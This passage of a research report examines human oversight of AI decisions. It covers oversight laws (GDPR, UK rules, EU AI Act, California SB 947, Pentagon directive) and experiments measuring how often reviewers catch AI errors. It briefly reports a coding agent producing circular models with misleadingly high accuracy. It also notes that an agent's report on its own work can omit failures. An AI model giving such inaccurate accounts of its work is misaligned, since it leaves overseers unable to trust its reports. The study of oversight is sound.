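These results differ from BCG's partly because of how the researchers chose the tasks. At BCG, ChatGPT could not solve the problems alone, so a person who did well must have contributed something. On many of the biology tests, the model scored higher alone than with a novice, who mainly passed on the question and reported an answer. Even a good answer on a screen may not be enough for practical work, as the small gains in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial suggest.

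### Software that does the task and software that shows how

In *Do It For Me vs. Do It With Me*, Khurana, Su and colleagues (2025) examined whether the form of an AI assistant's help matters. They built two assistants and tested both on 20 people doing data analysis in Google Sheets and visual design in Figma, a program for designing websites and apps. About half the participants often used spreadsheets, and none had used Figma.

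AutoCopilot tried to do the whole task from a written request. GuidedCopilot gave step-by-step instructions with pictures of the relevant buttons and menus. It could also automate small, repetitive steps, but only when the user started them, and the user could first correct details the program had taken from the request.

People completed much more of their tasks with GuidedCopilot than with AutoCopilot. In Google Sheets, they completed an average of 88.5% of the steps with GuidedCopilot and 35% with AutoCopilot. In Figma, the averages were 55% and 20%. Eleven of the 20 people finished their spreadsheet tasks with GuidedCopilot and six finished their Figma tasks, while nobody finished either with AutoCopilot. The work they completed was also more accurate with GuidedCopilot.

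When AutoCopilot made a mistake, users often had to undo work they had not watched it do. In one case, it coloured a whole spreadsheet when the user wanted only quantities above 40 coloured. Users made 192 trial-and-error attempts with AutoCopilot and 89 with GuidedCopilot. Most of the AutoCopilot attempts involved undoing its mistakes, whereas over half of the GuidedCopilot attempts were refinements, such as resizing a shape. Nine participants said GuidedCopilot's detailed instructions helped them verify the automated steps.

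But AutoCopilot was an error-prone prototype that struggled with requests that needed several operations. The two assistants also used different versions of GPT-4 and different methods of finding information, so they differed in more than their level of automation. The results are little help in estimating how often current software would fail at these tasks. They are more useful as evidence of what happens after a failure, when a person who has followed the steps has a better chance of finding the one that went wrong.

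Sixteen participants thought that GuidedCopilot was better for learning the steps of a task. This was their impression after a session of about an hour, not a test of what they could do without help. The BCG results are a reason for caution, although the consultants used a general chatbot, not a program designed to show them each step. Six participants still preferred AutoCopilot. They were mostly computer science professionals who wanted a quick draft that they could fix themselves, a reasonable preference for someone who can do so. One said that he didn't care how to make shapes in Figma and only wanted the work done.

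### Equal at what, with whom and by whose standard?

Some of the disagreement over whether AI equalises people comes from comparing different things. BCG's data scientists and the biology experts worked without AI, so their scores are useful to an organisation that has no specialist available and wants to know whether a beginner with AI would be an adequate substitute. An employer choosing between a specialist and a beginner who would both use AI needs a comparison like the one in IG's experiment, where some of the analysts had AI too. AI raised the analysts' outline grades by 0.3 points, the marketers' by 1.1 and the technologists' by 1.0, so the gap closed even though all three groups improved. For finished articles, it closed only for the marketers.

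Beginners can benefit greatly from AI without catching up to specialists. In *Orchestrating GenAI for Interdisciplinary Research* (2026), researchers who worked across two fields found AI most helpful in the field they knew less well. Only 26.67% of them were highly confident in that field, compared with 80% in their main one. They often wanted AI to point them to unfamiliar ideas, which they could then look up using their existing research skills. Their accounts describe how much AI helped them and do not establish that they could do a specialist's work in the second field, so the findings are compatible with the IG study.

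Whether a non-specialist can match a specialist depends on the task, because the AI's help must be good enough or the person must be able to correct it. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* describes an experiment with 758 knowledge workers, also run with BCG, in which AI improved performance on some tasks and worsened it on others that seemed about as difficult. MIT Sloan reports that using AI on a task beyond its ability lowered performance by an average of 19 percentage points. A commentary from the research institute Brookings attributes the drop to consultants following confident-sounding errors they lacked the expertise to detect.

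IG ran its experiment with 2024 technology, and Candelon and Bojinov expect these limits to shift as AI improves. If a future model wrote articles as well as IG's analysts did, a technologist could match them by leaving its draft unchanged. But he would not be checking the work, just as a nurse is not checking an image if she trusts it only because the program recorded it.

The standard of quality also varied. IG's grades reflected what the company wanted from its website. A technologist who cut the marketing language lost marks, though some readers may have preferred his version. At BCG, the data scientists' predictions were the standard for the prediction task, while GPT-4 Turbo graded the open-ended statistics answers using a method that a data scientist had validated. The biology tests had answer keys.

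Most desk work has no answer key, so someone who knows the field must judge whether a non-specialist's work is acceptable. Average grades are a limited guide, because two people can have the same average even if one of them occasionally makes a serious mistake. An employer who relies on their work needs to know which one does.

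## What do laws and company promises of a human in the loop require?

Laws and company rules that put a human in the loop mostly specify who the reviewer is and what power she has, with much less on how well she must do the job. None of the rules covered here sets a minimum review time, and none of the laws requires anyone to measure how many AI errors reviewers catch.

We can compare the rules by asking when the person must act, what she must know, what she may change, how much time she gets, and whether anyone measures if she catches errors.

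### The EU rule on solely automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions about people that a computer makes alone. It covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing a loan. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. In contract and consent cases, the person may also give their side, contest the outcome and ask for a human to step in.

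The article does not define how much a human must do before a decision stops being solely automated. The EU's data protection authorities partly filled this gap with guidelines in 2018. The guidelines require more than a token gesture from the human, who must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

In a recent case against Uber, the Dutch regulator found that no human took part in decisions to suspend or close drivers' accounts. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's systems automatically suspended accounts over suspected fraud or low customer reviews, and closed them permanently if the reviews stayed low. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered incidents between 2018 and 2022. The fine was also for failing to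 tell drivers enough about the automation. Uber has appealed. Biçer (2026), in *Dutch data regulator fines Uber nearly $1B over driver treatment, account suspensions*, reports that the company called the fine disproportionate and said people now take part in these decisions.

Involving people may satisfy Article 22, but it helps drivers only if those people reverse wrong suspensions. The article does not require Uber to count how often they do.

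A human can also be present and make little difference. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a score from SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost every case.

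The Court of Justice wanted to avoid a gap in people's protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could not get an explanation from SCHUFA, and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated.

After this ruling, Article 22 can apply even when a loan officer is involved, depending on how heavily the officer relies on the score. The court did not define how heavy that reliance must be. An officer who nearly always follows the score may still be making good decisions if the score is very accurate.

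### Meaningful human involvement in the UK

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU but has now replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D. Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* dates most of the wider reform to 5 February 2026. Organisations now have more freedom to let software make decisions, but strict conditions remain for sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must tell people about these decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

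These duties apply to significant decisions with "no meaningful human involvement", so whether they apply depends on what counts as meaningful. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has proposed criteria in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where ADM means automated decision-making. Under these criteria, the human should review the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it. The reviewer should also consider the data behind the decision and have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks.

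The human in the loop must check the decision about every person affected, because spot checks leave some decisions unchecked. The organisation should keep a record of her involvement. People who only design the system or enter the data do not count as the human in the loop.

These criteria come close to expert oversight, but a person can understand a system without being able to do its work. For example, a recruiter may understand how a scoring tool weighs answers and still be unable to judge who would make a good engineer.

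The guidance was apparently still a draft in late 2026. Mondaq reported that consultation closed on 29 May and that the ICO planned a final version for the summer. But on 13 November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. The ICO must also write a statutory code, which courts will have to take into account, but Mondaq does not expect it to take effect until 2027.

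The draft chapter on human involvement sets no minimum time for a review and no measure of errors caught. The ICO once proposed regular monitoring reports to flag reviewers who routinely agreed with the AI and could not show they had genuinely assessed its outputs, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019).

How often a reviewer agrees with an AI system is a poor measure of how many of its errors the reviewer catches. If the system is right in 95 cases out of 100, a perfect reviewer agrees with it 95 times and corrects the other five. A careless reviewer who changes five decisions at random also agrees 95 times, but will usually catch none of the errors and make five correct decisions wrong. To tell the two reviewers apart, someone has to find out which decisions were right.

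### Recruiters and low-scoring candidates

In its work on recruitment, the ICO spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many were probably making solely automated decisions, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO’s warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*.

The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most of the employers believed their tools only supported decisions, because a hiring manager looked at the scores and chose who went through. But the ICO frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to review the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates.

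In the ICO's case study, a tool marks each candidate red, amber or green. The manager has been trained to review everyone, but he concentrates on the greens, may look at some of the ambers and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO counts the rejections of red candidates as solely automated, even though a human clicked the button. One hiring round can therefore include meaningful human involvement for some candidates and none for others.

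This habit makes it very hard to catch the tool underrating a candidate, because nobody reads the answers that would reveal the mistake. The manager may discover that a candidate was overrated when he reads her answers or interviews her. An employer who checked only the quality of the people it hired would never discover that the tool had underrated others.

Thirty employers are too few to establish how common this is. The ICO also cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking platform, in which 37% of 1,000 HR and talent professionals automated rejections entirely.

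Under the ICO's approach, employers can either involve a person properly in the decision about every candidate, or let the software decide and provide the legal safeguards. The ICO acknowledges that employers use such tools to reduce human labour, and involving a person in every decision loses some of that saving.

The regulator also wants employers to test for bias, with monthly reviews, according to Mondaq's *UK data regulator calls for review of automated recruitment*. Such tests could show whether a tool treats a group unfairly, but not whether a manager notices when it misjudges one person.

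### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act applies to the design of a system as well as its use. Article 14 requires providers to build high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them. High-risk systems include many that organisations use in hiring, credit, education and public benefits.

The system must, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, enable the overseer to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output and spot malfunctions. She must be able to disregard or reverse an output and stop the system. The provider must also enable her to "remain aware" of automation bias, although awareness does not guarantee that she will resist it.

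Article 26(2) also requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It does not specify what the overseer must be competent at. A guided non-expert might qualify if the overseer only has to operate the software and understand its warnings, but the Act requires expert oversight if she must be able to do the work unaided. "Support" could reasonably include enough time, but the Act does not specify how much.

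Article 14 generally does not require a human in the loop. Someone on the loop who can intervene may be enough. The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, although the law may waive this for some police and border uses.

Adding a reviewer does not by itself exempt a system from these duties. The Act classifies systems mainly by their intended purpose. It exempts some that do not materially influence decisions, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task, but never a system in the listed areas that profiles people. A tool that profiles job applicants to score them therefore remains high-risk even if a manager approves every rejection.

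The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk AI. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

### California's rule on firing and discipline

California's SB 947, known as the No Robo Bosses Act, covers a narrower set of decisions. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. Under the signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to fire or discipline an employee. An employer that relies primarily on the system's output must direct a human to corroborate the decision.

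If the human reviewer finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, or if the employer cannot corroborate it, the employer must not use it to make the decision. But the Act does not require the reviewer to have any particular training or qualification, and it does not specify how long she should spend on the review.

The reviewer may use the data behind the output or other information, such as personnel files, examples of the employee's work and witness interviews. This choice could determine whether she catches a mistake. Suppose a faulty warehouse scanner misses half of an employee's parcels, and the software flags the employee as slow. The scanner's records would support the software, so the reviewer would have to look elsewhere or ask the employee, which the Act permits but does not require.

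An employer may also argue that it relied on the software only a little and so did not need corroboration. National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* notes that the Act does not define "primarily relies" and predicts litigation over the phrase. Under the Act, however, once someone shows in an enforcement case that an employer used such a system to make a disciplinary decision, the employer must prove that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules.

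The Act sets a civil penalty of $500 per violation. The labor commissioner, the state attorney general and local prosecutors can enforce it, but workers cannot sue under it, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026).

Lawmakers narrowed the bill. Earlier versions, shown in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), covered "workers" and the "deactivation" of their accounts. The final duties cover only employees, and only discipline or termination, so they may not protect gig drivers like those in the Uber case. Newsom had already vetoed a broader bill in 2025 that would also have covered hiring and promotion, HR Dive reported.

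### Promises about weapons and code

The US military uses looser wording. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not require a human in the loop. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, and it allows such weapons subject to testing and, in many cases, review by senior officials.

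A commander could therefore exercise her judgement when deciding where to send a weapon and how long it may operate, well before it selects a target. The appropriate level of judgement depends on the weapon and the situation, so the phrase doesn't specify when she must exercise it or how much time she must have. The directive requires operator training and realistic testing of the weapon, which could reveal some problems with supervision, but it doesn't specify what share of errors supervisors must catch.

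In February 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic came into conflict over the military's use of Anthropic's Claude models. The Pentagon wanted permission to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough for weapons that remove humans from the loop entirely. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

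Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company's own agreement with the Pentagon included the principle of human responsibility for the use of force. Responsibility is a different standard from a human in the loop, because a commander can be responsible for a strike on a target that nobody examined beforehand. Anthropic's restriction rules out removing people completely, but it does not specify what the remaining people must know or how long they must spend on each target.

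In March 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon would require junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted code changes, following outages in its retail business. Amazon disputed parts of the account. Such a rule would put a likely expert in the loop before a change takes effect, which is more than most of the laws guarantee. But seniority is only a rough guide to whether someone knows the particular code being changed, and a senior engineer with many changes to approve may not read each one closely.

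### The missing requirements

The table compares the rules on all five questions.

| Rule | When must the person act? | What must they know? | What may they change? | Minimum time? | Must anyone measure errors caught? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, with the 2018 guidelines | Before the decision, or afterwards on request | Enough to assess all the relevant data | The decision | None | No |
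| UK Articles 22A to 22D, with the ICO's draft guidance | Before the decision takes effect, in every case | The system's logic, outputs, limits and risks | The decision | None | No, though the organisation should record the person's involvement |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26(2) | During use, usually without approving each output | The system's capacities and limits, and automation bias | Any output, or whether the system keeps running | None | No |
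| California's SB 947 | Before the employer uses an output it primarily relies on | No set qualification | Whether the employer may use the output | None | No |
| Pentagon Directive 3000.09 | At no fixed point | How to operate the weapon | Depends on the weapon | None | No, though the weapon must pass realistic tests |
| Amazon's reported rule | Before the code change takes effect | Enough to hold a senior post | Whether the change goes ahead | None reported | None reported |

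Lawmakers have sensible reasons not to specify how many minutes a review must take. A late-attendance warning may need only a short review, while a fraud case may take days, and a longer review is not necessarily a more careful one. But if the law sets no limit at all, an organisation can give a reviewer full authority and too much work to use it. For example, a manager with 500 applications to review in an eight-hour day has less than a minute for each.

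Measuring errors is harder than recording approvals, because someone must establish the right answer. An employer may never learn how a rejected applicant would have performed. But a regulator could at least ask for tests on cases with known answers. Without evidence of this kind, it can confirm only that a review took place.

### Green's criticism

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that rules of this kind can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and found three main approaches. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some stress that officials keep their discretion, and some require meaningful human input.

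Green objects that people generally cannot do what the policies ask of them. He bases this on experiments and on studies of officials using algorithms. He also argues that the policies legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can answer complaints about a faulty algorithm by pointing to the human who has the final say, and so avoid asking whether it should use the algorithm at all.

The ICO's recruitment findings support part of the second objection. Employers described their tools as decision support because a manager was involved, and so treated the rules on automated decisions as irrelevant. The findings support the first objection less strongly. The managers barely looked at low-scoring candidates, so their behaviour does not show what they could have caught with enough time and effort. Experiments on reviewers are better evidence of that.

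Green proposes replacing human oversight with institutional oversight as the main safeguard. Before adopting an algorithm for a decision, an agency would have to justify that use and provide evidence that any human oversight it proposed would work. The public could then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

This would move the burden of proof from the individual reviewer to the institution that wants the algorithm. It would also answer the question about measurement that the laws leave open. But a public review can be slow and can approve a bad system. Green's proposal is for government agencies, and there is no obvious equivalent of democratic approval for a private employer's recruitment software. A regulator could still require a company to produce the same evidence.

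### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish writes that when something goes wrong, the person in the loop may take the blame as the nearest human operator, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. She compares that person to a car's crumple zone, the part that crumples in a crash to protect the driver.

One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room suggested that it had closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Early accounts put much of the blame on the operators. Another case is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447 into the Atlantic. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand with unreliable readings. They made serious errors,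 but Bainbridge had warned about this kind of sudden takeover.

Elish is concerned that responsibility falls on people who had limited control over the outcome, though she does not argue that operators are never at fault. A hiring manager who approves hundreds of scores a day and a senior engineer who signs off on code she had no time to read are in a similar position. If the employer sets the workload and the reviewer's name is on the approval, investigators can easily blame the reviewer without examining the employer's role.

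The law provides some protection. In *AdTech 3.0*, the ICO says that organisations remain accountable for personal data when they hand tasks to an AI agent. According to Data Protection Report, the ICO also wanted reviewers to be confident that their employers would not penalise them for overriding an AI system. But a company that is legally liable can still discipline the employee who clicked "approve". A reviewer can fairly take more of the blame if she had the knowledge, time and authority to refuse.

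### The case for a named person

One reason to keep a person in the process is that a named person with authority gives those affected someone to argue with and hold responsible. This reason applies even when reviewers miss many errors that nobody has pointed out to them.

In the Uber case, for example, Biçer says the company suspended some drivers because it suspected them of taking unnecessary detours to earn more. A driver might know that the police had closed the usual road. An employee who saw only the route might never guess this, but she could lift the suspension once the driver explained. Because the driver supplies the missing evidence, the employee mainly needs to be willing to listen and have the authority to reverse the decision.

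Responsibility can also improve a decision before anyone appeals. An official who must sign a refusal and defend her reasons has some motive to look for good ones. A court can later question her about those reasons, and her employer can retrain or replace her if they were poor.

A person without authority provides little oversight. Under SB 947, an employer who relied primarily on software for a decision must give the employee a person to contact for more information, but that person need not have the power to reverse the decision. As written, the UK safeguards are stronger, since people can contest a decision as well as ask about it.

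Green's proposal is compatible with such a right, because an agency could prove that its system works before adopting it and still appoint someone to hear appeals. But appeals do not protect against errors that nobody reports. A job applicant who never learns that software scored her answers is unlikely to challenge a wrong score, so she depends on a reviewer to notice the mistake.

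## How often do human reviewers catch AI errors, and does expertise help?

In experiments with planted errors, inexperienced radiologists caught about a fifth of an AI system's mistakes, while senior trainees on an arguably easier task caught about nine-tenths. Experts usually did better than beginners, but in two of the studies below they still missed more than half of the errors. At least one company that used AI to write more code let a growing share of it through without human review, so reviewers had no chance to catch errors in that code.

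### Radiologists and a simulated AI

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. With each image, they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from an AI system. The system was simulated, so the researchers could choose when it would be wrong.

The first ten suggestions were a training set and were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong. The radiologists' ratings depended heavily on whether the suggestion was right:

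| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column shows the catch rate. The wrongful override rate is 100% minus the middle column, so it was between 18% and 20% in all three groups. The very experienced radiologists caught more than twice as many errors as the inexperienced ones, and wrongly overrode correct suggestions about as often. The inexperienced radiologists corrected about one in five wrong suggestions and replaced about one in five correct suggestions with a wrong rating.

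The inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow the system when it rated a mammogram as more suspicious than it was. In a clinic, that mistake can lead to unnecessary tests.

Nobody read the mammograms without suggestions, a limitation the researchers acknowledged, according to Diagnostic Imaging. Some of the 12 mammograms may have been hard to rate anyway, so the wrong suggestions may not explain the whole drop. A wrong rating can also be a small error on the scale rather than a missed cancer.

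In an eye-tracking study described in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the median share of cancers that readers found fell from 71% to 39% when the AI had missed the cancer. Their eyes also settled on these cases less often and for less time. At least part of the problem therefore seems to arise before radiologists weigh the AI's opinion against their own, and expertise cannot help them recognise a tumour they have barely looked at.

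### Trainees at two stages

Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, tested 20 doctors training as radiologists. Ten were in their first three years. The other ten were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a period of specialist training in breast imaging.

Each trainee read 15 invented cases, written by a chatbot and checked by two radiologists. Each case described the patient and the findings in words, without images, and gave an AI estimate of cancer risk. About half of the estimates each trainee saw were deliberately wrong. The trainee then chose what to do next, such as a biopsy or a follow-up scan.

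The early-stage trainees chose correctly in 77.3% of cases when the AI's estimate was right and 45.3% when it was wrong. The advanced trainees' accuracy barely changed, at 90.7% and 89.3%. The difference was largest for cancers that the AI had labelled as lower-risk, where early-stage trainees chose correctly in 48% of cases, compared with 92% when the estimate was right.

The advanced trainees were also much better at telling when to distrust the AI. They rated their confidence in its estimates from 1 to 5, giving a median of 5 to the right ones and 1 to the wrong ones. The early-stage trainees' medians were 4 and 3.

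These advanced trainees resisted wrong advice much better than Dratsch and colleagues' very experienced radiologists, most likely because their task was easier. Somebody had already found everything relevant in the images and written it down, whereas a radiologist reading a mammogram has to find the evidence before she can notice that the AI's advice contradicts it. The wrong estimates also differed from the right ones by at least 33 percentage points, so anyone who understood the written findings could easily see the contradiction.

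Automation bias doesn't explain all of the early-stage trainees' mistakes. Even when the AI gave them a correct estimate for a cancer, they chose the right part of the BI-RADS scale only 44% of the time, apparently because many didn't know how to classify the findings. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, concludes that gaps in knowledge contribute to diagnostic failure about as much as cognitive biases do, and adds that training aimed only at the biases has had inconsistent results.

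### Physicians with a misleading chatbot

Expertise can mean knowledge of AI as well as experience in a specialty. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate a chatbot's answers critically.

The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three physicians then graded the answers without knowing which group each came from.

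Physicians given unaltered advice averaged 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed advice averaged 73.3%. The first group's preferred diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases and the second group's in 76.1%.

These averages understate the gap between the groups on the flawed cases, because three of the second group's six cases contained no planted error. If both groups did equally well on those three, the gap in correct diagnoses on the other three was about 29 percentage points.

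Chatbot use was voluntary, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted it. A physician who never read a wrong recommendation had no chance to be misled by it or to catch it. The trial therefore measures how much wrong advice harmed the performance of a group of physicians who were free to ignore it, which is slightly different from a catch rate.

A 20-hour course was not enough to protect these physicians. All of them had taken it, so the trial cannot show whether it gave them partial protection. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether the flawed advice left them worse off than no advice would have.

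Sánchez considers the evidence that AI can impair clinicians' performance limited, because it comes from single studies or designs with important weaknesses. He does not think it establishes how large or lasting the effects are. That seems fair for the exact percentages, but in each of the medical experiments, wrong advice made at least the less experienced clinicians, or the group as a whole, clearly less accurate.

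### Experts and novices with an AI agent

Office workers increasingly have to review longer work that an AI agent has produced over many steps, rather than a single rating or diagnosis. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched 20 professionals at a large technology company do this. They classed eight as experts in data science and 12 as novices, based on the participants' self-reported experience and confidence.

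All participants had 30 minutes to build a model that predicted which employees would leave a company, with help from a coding agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. As the written instructions mentioned, the data did not record who had left, so someone had to invent a stand-in for that information, for example by treating people with certain working patterns as likely leavers.

When given only the instructions, the agent tended to build a circular model. It used some columns of the data to define who counted as a leaver, then used the same columns to "predict" the leavers. This is like defining a tall person as anyone over 180 centimetres and then predicting who is tall from their height. The reported accuracy of 90% or more was therefore no evidence that the model could predict who would leave.

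Fifteen participants produced a working model, and 11 of those models were circular. None of those 11 participants noticed. The circular models came from four of the six experts (67%) and seven of the nine novices (78%) who had a working model. With so few people, that difference is not real evidence that expertise helped. Ma and colleagues describe their findings as a source of hypotheses for larger studies.

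Experts did understand their own work better than novices. In questions afterwards about the data and the model, experts averaged 51% and novices 22%. Only two participants noticed the circularity or deliberately avoided it, and both were data scientists with high expertise scores. But three of the eight experts scored zero for understanding. One of them got no benefit from his expertise because he handed the work to three subagents (further agents working under the main one), ignored their intermediate steps and ran out of time before he could review the result.

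The participants who worked carefully and understood their analysis best also finished less, completing 30% of the required work on average, compared with 76% for the others. A manager who looked only at finished notebooks would have favoured the participants who understood less.

Some novices tried to check the agent. One kept reading even though she said she could not "really pick out issues". Two others got the AI to check its own work. One had agents criticise each other, and the other asked the AI whether everything required was there. Both ended up with complete notebooks but circular models. Their checks could confirm that every part was present, but neither novice knew enough to ask whether the central idea made sense.

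Participants also looked for flaws in a prepared analysis with the AI switched off. Most flaws visible in the text were easy to find. For instance, 70% objected that the analysis left out people who had not adopted the tool it was meant to study. But nobody caught a passage that explained what a negative correlation would mean when the reported correlations were practically zero. Catching it required comparing the text with the numbers. Participants had no AI to defer to, so automation bias cannot explain the failure. Reviewers may be poor at checking claims against evidence unless prompted.

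### Reviewers who share the system's bias

In all these experiments, the reviewer had to discover that the AI was wrong. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) instead told people about the flaw. Their study, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre.

The researchers recruited 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay. The researchers paid each professional according to how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

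About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third had advice from a "generic" AI that took gender and nationality into account, favouring men strongly and Germans less strongly. The rest had a "fair" AI that ignored both characteristics. The researchers told people which system they had and warned users of the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed how much each characteristic had counted for or against an applicant.

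People followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one, but they didn't follow either very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. EU Policy Lab (2024), the Joint Research Centre team behind the project, wrote that overseers "largely ignored AI advice". Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a program's advice that is roughly the opposite of automation bias.

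This weak influence still changed the outcome. Professionals who decided alone tended to favour women. Those who used the fair AI did not, and those who used the generic AI tended to favour men. The generic AI also shifted decisions against Italians, and the fair AI did not reduce nationality bias.

German professionals tended to prefer German applicants, and Italian professionals tended to prefer Italian ones. These preferences affected their choices about as much with either AI as without one. A German manager who preferred German applicants therefore had little reason to object when the generic AI favored them too. Because she and the program would make the same mistake for similar reasons, her agreement would add nothing, though it might look like independent confirmation. With the fair AI, the same manager might override a sound recommendation because it conflicted with her preference.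 A reviewer like this has a low catch rate for errors she agrees with and a high wrongful override rate for correct outputs she dislikes.

Some professionals may have recognised the discrimination and accepted it anyway. Most would have earned more by always following whichever AI they had, and the generic AI was somewhat better at predicting performance in the researchers' own tests. The 13 participants interviewed afterwards tended to put their company's interests above their own view of what was fair, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. Even a manager with years of experience in recruitment needs her employer to tell her whether to reject a profitable but discriminatory recommendation.

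The experiment used short profiles and payments of about five euros, and some participants questioned the choice of characteristics and the form of the AI's advice. Real hiring decisions have larger consequences and are usually based on more information. Even so, the results undermine the common argument that human oversight will correct a program's bias. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that organisations should also monitor the results of decisions instead of relying on individual overseers alone.

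### Why errors get harder to catch as AI improves

Dratsch and colleagues' simulated system was wrong in 30% of the test cases, and the altered chatbot advice was wrong in half. Few hospitals would knowingly use a system that was wrong so often. If an AI makes one mistake in 100 cases, a radiologist who reads 40 mammograms a day will see a mistake about once every two and a half days.

People who search images for a target tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. After repeatedly finding nothing, people learn to stop searching sooner and want stronger evidence before they report a target. Both habits are sensible when nearly every case is normal, but they make the exceptions easier to miss. The effect is best known from visual search, so it applies most directly to scans and other images. It may be weaker or stronger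 when people review text or code.

If reviewers are also more likely to miss AI errors when those errors are rare, they will catch a smaller share at work than they did in these experiments. The planted errors might also have been more or less obvious than the mistakes a real system makes. For both reasons, a hospital cannot assume that its reviewers will match the catch rate in a published study.

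Reviewers also have less reason to make an effort when the last few hundred outputs were right. In Ma and colleagues' study, participants who trusted AI more at the start were much more confident in their work at the end, although their notebooks were no better than other participants'. Participants' accounts of how closely they supervised AI were also unreliable. Seven of the 12 novices left more to the agent than they had said they usually would, and none left less. The experts described themselves more accurately and sometimes did more than they had claimed. An organisation that asks its reviewers whether they check carefully may therefore get the most misleading answers from the people least able to check.

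As models improve, they also make fewer obvious mistakes, such as a program that crashes or a report with missing pages, and a larger share of the remaining mistakes look like good work. The circular model ran properly, and its accuracy was impressive. Only someone who knew that it is hard to predict who will leave a job would have seen that accuracy as a warning sign.

Fluent writing has a similar effect. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which people treated ChatGPT's polished style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign that an answer was accurate. Some experienced programmers also use shortcuts, such as treating an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do or assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. These shortcuts save time and are usually right, so programmers have little reason to drop them. But an agent's report of its own work can leave out a failure,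 and someone who reads only the report will miss it.

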